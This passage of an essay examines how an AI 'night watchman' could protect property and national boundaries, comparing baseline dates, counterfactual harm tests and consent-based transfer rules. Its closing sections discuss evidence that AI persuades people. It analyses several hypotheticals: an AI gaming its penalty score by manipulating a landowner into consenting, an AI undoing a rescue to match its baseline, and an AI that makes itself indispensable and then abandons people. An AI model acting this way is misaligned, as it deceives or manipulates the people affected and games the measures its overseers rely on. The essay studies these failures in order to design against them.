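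An AI can also learn about present boundaries by experiment. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) tested this in *Discovering What You Can Control*, using simulated robots whose observations included up to 100 irrelevant signals. Their method keeps the signals that behave differently when the robot follows a structured pattern of movements than when it acts at random. In 11 of 12 settings, robots trained on these signals did as well as robots given the correct list.

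Choosing signals by their statistical association with the robot's actions often failed, because some irrelevant signals closely resembled relevant ones. In the hardest version of a running task, the robot averaged 33 with that approach, 436 with the experimental method and 472 with the correct list of signals.

No AI can run such an experiment on year 0. Experiments would also be a poor way to find other people's boundaries today, because an AI that tested for them at random would cross the boundaries it was meant to protect.

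### What a date means without a single clock

Some researchers who developed the theory of boundaries doubt that a single timeline is the right framework for it. Scott Garrabrant (2022), in *Boundaries vs Frames*, avoids treating an agent as embedded in linear time. He thinks of time and separation as basically the same concept, and suggests that the history of an agent's development might be part of its boundary. If so, a snapshot from a single date would omit part of the boundary. Garrabrant accepts that his view is not yet very workable as advice, and that a simple notion of time is better than nothing if it leads to something useful.

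An order of causes, which Davidad prefers to a global clock, is easier to apply. Wentworth (2022) explains a similar idea in *Against Time in Agent Models*, using computer programs that run in parallel. The steps within each program have a definite order, but a step in one program and a step in another may have no fixed order. Lamport (1978) had called this a partial order in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. He later explained that the idea came from special relativity, where one event precedes another only if it could have affected it, and observers can disagree about the order of two events if neither could have affected the other.

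On this view, "as of deployment" could mean a set of events that includes every cause of each event in it. Suppose Ana sells plot 1 to Cleo, who immediately sells it to Ben. The AI starts up so far away that no signal can pass between the two places in time to put the sales before or after its start. The order of causes allows a map to include neither sale, only the first, or both, so the map could give the plot to Ana, Cleo or Ben. A map could not include only the second sale, because Cleo had to buy the plot before she could sell it.

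Ambiguity about the order of distant events hardly matters for land on Earth. Light can cover half the planet's circumference in about 0.07 seconds, so any two events on Earth separated by a longer interval have a definite order. The ambiguity could matter for digital accounts that change many times a second. For a settlement four light-years away, it would cover roughly the four years before deployment and the four years after.

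Lamport also showed how a network of computers can use logical clocks to put all its events in a single order. Rival powers could agree on a similar system of timestamps. But where causes don't determine the order, the powers would have to choose one, and anyone with a sale near the cut-off would have a stake in the choice.

### Fences, registers and treaties

Detection works better for bodies and buildings than for ownership. In year 15, a fence around plot 3 might show that Ben controls it, but the fence would look the same whether he had bought the land or seized it.

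National borders pose a similar problem. Garrabrant imagines sorting atoms into those that belong to the United States, those that belong to Canada, and those that belong to neither or are ambiguous. Anyone doing this must already know from treaties and surveys where the border is. An algorithm that looked for places where little information crosses might instead draw the border along a mountain range or between two language areas.

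Critch replied to Garrabrant that his concept should include social boundaries, which he claimed are very often Markov blankets in a more abstract space than the physical world of particles. This may be true, but someone has to choose the abstract variables. If one of them is "the owner named in the land register", the people who compiled the register have already identified the boundary, just as someone who gives a model a variable for the grasshopper has already identified the grasshopper.

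For property and borders, the AI mostly needs documents, and old ones may be missing or forged. The exception is a rolling baseline that follows possession, which requires the AI to detect who is on the land.

Even with a genuine and complete document, an AI has to work out where the boundary it describes lies on the ground. If a treaty from 1900 puts a border in the middle of a river and the river has since changed course, the AI has to know whether the border moved with it.

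## Which later changes should move a protected boundary

An AI that knows exactly where every boundary stood on the chosen date still has to decide which later changes to accept. In the valley, a snapshot with no transfer rule treated Ben's gift to Cleo the same as his seizure of plot 3, and choosing another date did not help. The AI needs a test that accepts the gift and rejects the seizure. One candidate is causation, under which the AI is responsible only for changes that would not have happened without it. Another is consent, under which a protected boundary moves when the person it protects agrees.

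### Comparing the world with one that has no AI

The causal test needs a picture of the world without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. To make that world well defined, they imagine that the starting signal travels along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let *X* be the event that the signal gets through. One version of their penalty is

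*R* = the maximum, over all possible worlds *w*, of | P(*V*(*w*) given *X*) − P(*V*(*w*) given not *X*) |

Here *V*(*w*) is a very long list of facts about the world *w*, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI has a low impact if every combination of these facts is about as likely with the AI as without it.

For a boundary constraint, the list would record who holds each plot. If the AI starts in year 10, the inaction baseline still includes Ben's gift in year 12 and his seizure of plot 3 in year 14, because both happen without the AI. In year 15 this baseline protects two plots for Ana, six for Ben and two for Cleo, the same as the rolling baseline. If the AI stops Ben from seizing plot 3, Ana keeps it, and the actual world differs from the baseline by one plot. The AI could remove that difference by letting Ben take the plot.

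The same happens if the AI stops an invasion. The invaders still win in the comparison world, so returning to the baseline means letting the army back in. The agent in the Vase world offset its rescue in the same way when it put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna's hybrid, which restarts the comparison after each reward, would help only if the designers had already decided which defences earn a reward.

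Armstrong and Levinstein wanted an AI that changes very little, but a night watchman should change a great deal. If it cut the chance of a conquest from 40% to 1%, and the list recorded nothing else, *R* would be 0.39. Armstrong and Levinstein would let designers open a loophole for particular large effects that the designers want. But a loophole for a night watchman would have to specify which changes the watchman should prevent, and the causal test does not help specify them.

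The result also depends on what "without the AI" means. Lindner and colleagues point out that a world where nobody deployed the AI differs from one where it is running but does nothing, because its presence can affect people. Suppose Ben stays at home only because he expects the AI to stop him. If the AI is running but idle, he may still expect this, in which case Ana keeps plot 3 in the comparison world. If nobody switched it on, he takes the plot.

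Armstrong and Levinstein would hide whether the AI is active, so that it affects the world only through its decisions. An AI night watchman would then lose its power to deter, and rivals who had signed a treaty about the AI would know about it anyway. Armstrong and Levinstein also expect that people would try again if the signal to activate the AI failed, so the baseline world without the AI may soon contain it unless the designers exclude later attempts.

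### A comparison world with different people

The two worlds diverge even if the AI does very little. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to count this as a high impact, since many minor events could have swung the result. They therefore ask which changes someone could have predicted, and compare probabilities instead of two detailed histories.

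Over decades, small differences also change which people are born, as in Parfit's argument about old wrongs. Dora, who was born in the valley in year 11, may not exist in the comparison world. If the AI used one detailed history as its baseline, it might find that she held nothing in year 40 and that the plots she had bought belonged to somebody who was never actually born.

Comparing probabilities solves the breakfast problem but not Dora's. An AI guarding the gate of plot 1 might calculate that, without the AI, Ana's family would have had a 60% chance of still holding the plot in year 40. But the AI has to know whom to let in, and it can't work that out from the probability.

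### Losses that would have happened anyway

A more modest version of the causal test leaves the protected boundaries to some other rule. It only requires that the AI itself not leave people worse off than they would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm in this way. They compare how well off a person is with how well off the person would have been if the agent had taken some default action:

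harm = the expected value of max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual)), given what actually happened

Suppose half of all patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% of patients survive, but 10% of those who receive the second treatment die from it when they would have recovered untreated.

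Two AI guards could differ in the same way. One might sometimes fail to stop thieves from taking Ana's land, while the other might sometimes evict her itself. If Ana kept her land equally often under both, a test of outcomes alone could not distinguish them.

The comparison can miss a harm when someone else would have done the same thing. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so by a simple comparison Alice did him no harm. An AI could similarly take plot 3 from Ana the day before Ben was going to. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone choosing whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels about to kill them all. The drone cannot tell which is which and bombs the refugees. They would have died in any case, but the drone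 still seems to have harmed them.

Richens and colleagues handle the golf clubs case by holding Eve's behaviour fixed. Eve did not rob Bob, because Alice robbed him first. If Alice had left him alone and Eve had still not robbed him, he would have his clubs, so Alice harmed him directly.

Richens and colleagues do not always hold the other person's behaviour fixed. In one of their examples, Alice steals $1 from Bob just before Eve would have stolen $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot rescue him, shoots him to spare him the pain. Both examples have the same causal structure, but most people would blame the thief more readily than the shooter. Richens and colleagues therefore use the direct comparison for the theft, which gives a harm of $1, and the full comparison for the shooting, which gives no harm.

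An AI could appeal to the second example if it seized half a province to keep out a neighbour who would have taken all of it. The designers would have to choose the comparison in advance, because the causal facts don't settle which one is right. For a rule against crossing boundaries, the direct comparison seems safer, because otherwise the AI could excuse any seizure by predicting a worse one.

Beckers and colleagues use a broader definition of causation, which allows other facts to be held fixed at their actual values when testing what an act caused. Richens and colleagues object that under this definition, too many choices count as harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot the soldier if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second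 sharpshooter kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. But the first sharpshooter did not fire, and if that fact is held fixed, a rescue would have worked, so under this definition the officer harmed the soldier. An AI with a duty to defend could be in the officer's position whenever resisting one invasion would provoke another.

### The missing default

The definition of harm also leaves open what the agent should have done. Richens and colleagues let the user choose this default action, and write that they "do not provide a method for determining the desired default action". Their example shows that the choice can decide whether an act is harmful. If Alice does not give Bob any golf clubs, she normally fails to benefit him but does not harm him. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him,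 even though her act and its result are the same as in the first case.

Beckers and colleagues choose a default level of well-being instead, and count an outcome as harmful only if it falls below that level. The level can depend on the context, and people may disagree about it. Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage because it shows what the disagreement is about. For example, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may be using different defaults. This helps in analysing a dispute, but a night watchman has to act on plot 3 while Ana and Ben are still arguing.

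### Boundaries as the default

Chris Lakin has suggested that boundaries could supply the default. He starts from the idea that nobody can rely on forcing other people to do things they haven't agreed to. Alice cannot control Bob, so by default she should mind her own business. Agreements add a limited number of duties. A doctor who has agreed to treat a patient harms him by walking away when the patient has a heart attack, but a passing mule farmer who walks away does not. Lakin also counts laws that require people to rescue others as agreements, because he holds that people agree to them by living in the society.

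This works fairly well for bodies, because the AI can locate Ana's skin without deciding who has wronged whom, but it is circular for disputed land. Suppose Ana walks onto plot 5 in year 11. If the plot is Ben's, she should stay out by default, and she harms him by entering. If it is hers, he should leave by default, and he harms her by staying. The AI cannot choose between these defaults until it knows whether the seizure in year 5 moved the boundary. The golf shop case has the same structure, because Alice's duty to hand over the clubs depends on an earlier payment.

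A starting date can remove the circularity. If the parties accept a map for one date, the AI can use it to judge the next event, then update the map with that judgement before judging the following event. Each judgement then depends only on earlier ones. Lakin's default can therefore supplement a starting date but not replace it.

Lakin's use of agreements does not cover every case in which people come to depend on an AI. In a discussion under the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a reader imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. This AI has not obviously crossed anyone's boundary. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be theft, but an AI that made itself indispensable without promising anything would have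 broken no agreement.

Living in a society may, conversely, count as agreeing to too much. If Ana agrees to every law by staying in the valley, she has agreed in advance to a law that gives plot 3 to Ben. A transfer rule therefore needs a narrower idea of consent.

### Boundary protocols

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad says he wants boundaries to help formalise rules against doing harm and against disrespecting people's autonomy. The two aims conflict in his surgeon example, because an AI that stopped the cut to protect the patient's skin would override her decision to have the operation.

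Critch's idea of a boundary protocol would give a patient a way to let a surgeon cross the patient's boundary. Davidad thinks the full idea, if it works, would be strictly better than his own use of boundaries, but he does not see how to work out the mathematics.

*Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023), an essay about norms that might appeal even to civilisations that never meet, gives an informal version. Critch says that respecting a boundary means approaching it in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. For example, a visitor should ask before entering a home. One reviewer thought it plausible but far from clear that such norms would be so widely shared, and noted that Critch had so far produced few compelling mathematical models of boundaries.

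A usable protocol would also have to record what someone has agreed to. A patient who consents to the removal of a tumour has not consented to the removal of a kidney. Consent can also let someone cross a boundary without moving it, as when Ana rents plot 1 to Ben for a season. A transfer rule covers only consent that moves a boundary, so the protocol would have to specify for the AI when Ben may farm there and when he must leave.

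### Judging holdings by their history

Nozick's distinction between time-slice and historical principles helps explain why a date alone is not enough. Under a current time-slice principle, whether a distribution is just depends only on how much people have at one moment, while under a historical principle it also depends on how they came to have it.

Nozick's best-known example in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. People start with a distribution that everyone accepts as just. Over a season, a million of them each pay 25 cents extra to watch Chamberlain play, so he gains $250,000. Nozick argues that if the first distribution was just and everyone paid willingly, the new one is just too. Anyone who wanted to preserve the first distribution would have to forbid the payments or keep taking the money back.

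Baselines without a transfer rule have a similar fault. An AI with a fixed baseline set before the basketball season would treat all $250,000 as stolen from the fans. This extends Nozick's distinction, since his time-slice principles concern only the pattern of a distribution, while a protected map specifies who owns what.

### A date plus a transfer rule

A date and a transfer rule can be combined in a simple procedure:

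1. Start with the map of holdings on the chosen date.
2. Take the later events in the order in which they happened.
3. For each event, ask whether the person whom the map currently names as the holder agreed to the change.
4. If so, put the new holder on the map. If not, leave the map as it is.
5. Protect the boundaries on the final map.

The table applies this procedure to the ten plots, using the same events as before.

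| Year | Event | Starting from the year-10 map | Starting from the year-0 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ben seizes plots 5 and 6 from Ana | already on the map | rejected |
| 8 | Ana sells plot 4 to Cleo | already on the map | accepted |
| 12 | Ben gives plot 10 to Cleo | accepted | accepted |
| 14 | Ben takes plot 3 from Ana | rejected | rejected |
| 15 | Protected plots | Ana 3, Ben 5, Cleo 2 | Ana 5, Ben 3, Cleo 2 |

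Both versions now treat the gift and the later seizure correctly. They differ only on plots 5 and 6, which Ben seized before year 10. The choice of date therefore matters only for wrongs committed before it.

An earlier date gives the AI more events to judge, and one mistake can lead to others. If a forged deed persuaded the AI that Ana had sold plots 5 and 6 to Ben, it would accept everything he later did with them. If the AI judges each transfer correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 90% chance of getting every transfer right in a chain of ten, and a 37% chance in a chain of a hundred.

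### A gift of stolen land

Suppose that in year 12 Ben gives Cleo plot 5, which he had seized from Ana, instead of plot 10. Cleo knows nothing about the seizure. On the map that starts in year 10, plot 5 belongs to Ben before the gift, so Ana still ends up with three plots, Ben with five and Cleo with two. On the map that starts in year 0, plot 5 still belongs to Ana, so Ben's agreement does not transfer it. Ana ends up with five plots, Ben with four and Cleo with one.

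Cleo accepted the gift in good faith and loses it because of something that happened seven years earlier. She paid nothing for the plot, so returning it leaves her no poorer than before the gift, unless she has since built a house on it. If she had bought the plot, she would also lose the money she paid.

The AI could instead leave Cleo on plot 5 and give Ana plot 10, which Ben still has. The totals would be five, three and two, as in the case where Ben gave away plot 10. But this goes beyond the procedure, because the AI would take a plot that Ben held legitimately and give Ana a different plot from the one she lost. Ana might want plot 5 back because her parents are buried there.

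Protecting everyone who acquires land in good faith would also let thieves profit by selling what they take. In the seizure model, suppose Ben sells a stolen plot to an innocent buyer for its full value of 10 before the AI can return it to Ana. The buyer keeps the land, and Ben gains 7 after the cost of seizing it. Making him compensate Ana would remove that gain only if he still had the money.

### Changes that nobody agreed to

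Some changes should move the boundary even though the holder objects. Courts order debtors to sell property, and governments collect taxes and force owners to sell land for railways. If the AI treated all such changes as theft, it would prevent much of what ordinary governments do. Other changes involve no decision by the holder. If Ana dies without a will, she cannot agree to pass her plots to anyone.

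The designers could add a list of public procedures that also move boundaries. But, as with a baseline that follows the law, whoever controlled those procedures could then take land by changing them. To limit this, the parties could agree on the list when they agree on the original map, so that no government could later add new grounds for taking land without the others' consent. The rule would then no longer depend on consent to each transfer, because the agreement of a few powerful states would replace Ana's.

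The procedure also has to specify who may consent for a group. A government might agree to cede a province while the people who live there object, or the residents might want to leave while the government objects. In either case, a date and a transfer rule don't determine whether the boundary should move until someone decides whose consent counts.

### Manufactured consent

A transfer rule stops Ben from taking plot 3 by force, but he can still gain it by getting Ana to sign it over. The rule therefore gives him a reason to manufacture her consent. People have long done this with threats and lies, and AI also offers skilled persuasion at low cost.

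Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI could persuade people to donate real money. In one of four experiments, 2,888 people had a text conversation with an AI, a professional fundraiser or a control chatbot that discussed something unrelated. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 fundraisers came from a firm that had collected £824,297 for the same charity, and they earned £140 an hour. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

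Compared with the control group, people who talked to the fundraisers gave about 7 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. The median conversation lasted ten minutes in both groups. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and could no longer detect an effect of either kind of conversation.

That fading matters for boundaries because a transfer is usually permanent. If Ana signs plot 3 over to Ben after a persuasive conversation and changes her mind in the spring, the AI will still protect Ben's claim.

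The experiment shows that AI can strongly affect a small, real decision, but it is only indirect evidence about land and doesn't show that AI can persuade people to give up their homes. People give away part of an unexpected £1 much more easily than a field, and the participants had chosen to take part in a paid study. Giving to a well-known charity after hearing facts about its work is also not manufactured consent.

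*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied a decision closer to signing a document. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI encouraged people to sign real petitions, which required their names and email addresses. It raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If the same applied to land sales, an AI would be most successful at persuading owners who were already thinking of selling.

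Even a weak effect could be profitable. Suppose a conversation with Ana costs Ben 0.1 and the plot is still worth 10. Trying once is worthwhile if the chance that she signs is above 1%, whereas a seizure was worthwhile only if its chance of lasting was above 30%. If each conversation independently had a 2% chance of success, fifty would give him a 64% chance. That figure is probably too high, since someone who has refused forty times is likely to refuse again, but Ben could also have his AI approach every landowner in the valley.

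### Testing whether consent is genuine

*Acausal normalcy* suggests a standard for consent. Someone who lets another person influence their beliefs should receive beliefs that are "true and helpful rather than false or harmful". An AI could apply part of this standard to a sale by checking Ben's factual claims and cancelling the transfer if he had lied about something important.

Ana could not be expected to notice the lies herself. In the experiments on political opinions, also by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. A truth test would therefore remove one unfair method but leave Ben free to overwhelm Ana with accurate claims that all favoured selling.

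Limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies might make it less persuasive. Without restrictions, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, it changed opinions no more than debaters who had received extra coaching. But these limits may not have the same effect on petition signatures, because in the petition experiments the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

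A waiting period fits the evidence better. The rule could require Ana to confirm the sale after, say, six months, during which neither Ben nor his AI could contact her about it. The effect on donations faded over time, which suggests that some manufactured consent would also fade during the wait. However, people in the follow-up were making a fresh decision, and someone who has already signed may be reluctant to back out. The rule would also delay every honest sale.

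The protecting AI may itself have a reason to manufacture consent. Suppose it uses davidad's formula with the year-10 map and the transfer rule, but without the resource term. After Ben takes plot 3, the score is −1. The AI can bring it back to 0 by removing Ben or by persuading Ana to sign the plot over to him. Persuasion requires no force and may be easier. The designers could refuse to count any consent the AI had sought, but the AI might still influence Ana indirectly, for example through what it told her about her chances of getting the plot back.

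Critch similarly says, in a passage quoted in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, that an AI should not interfere too much with how people decide whether to correct it. He describes this as respecting a boundary around their ability to make that decision. Ana's decision to sell would need the same protection. But davidad has conceded that psychological manipulation is a weak point of the boundary concept, and an AI that cannot detect manipulation would record a signature obtained that way as an ordinary sale.
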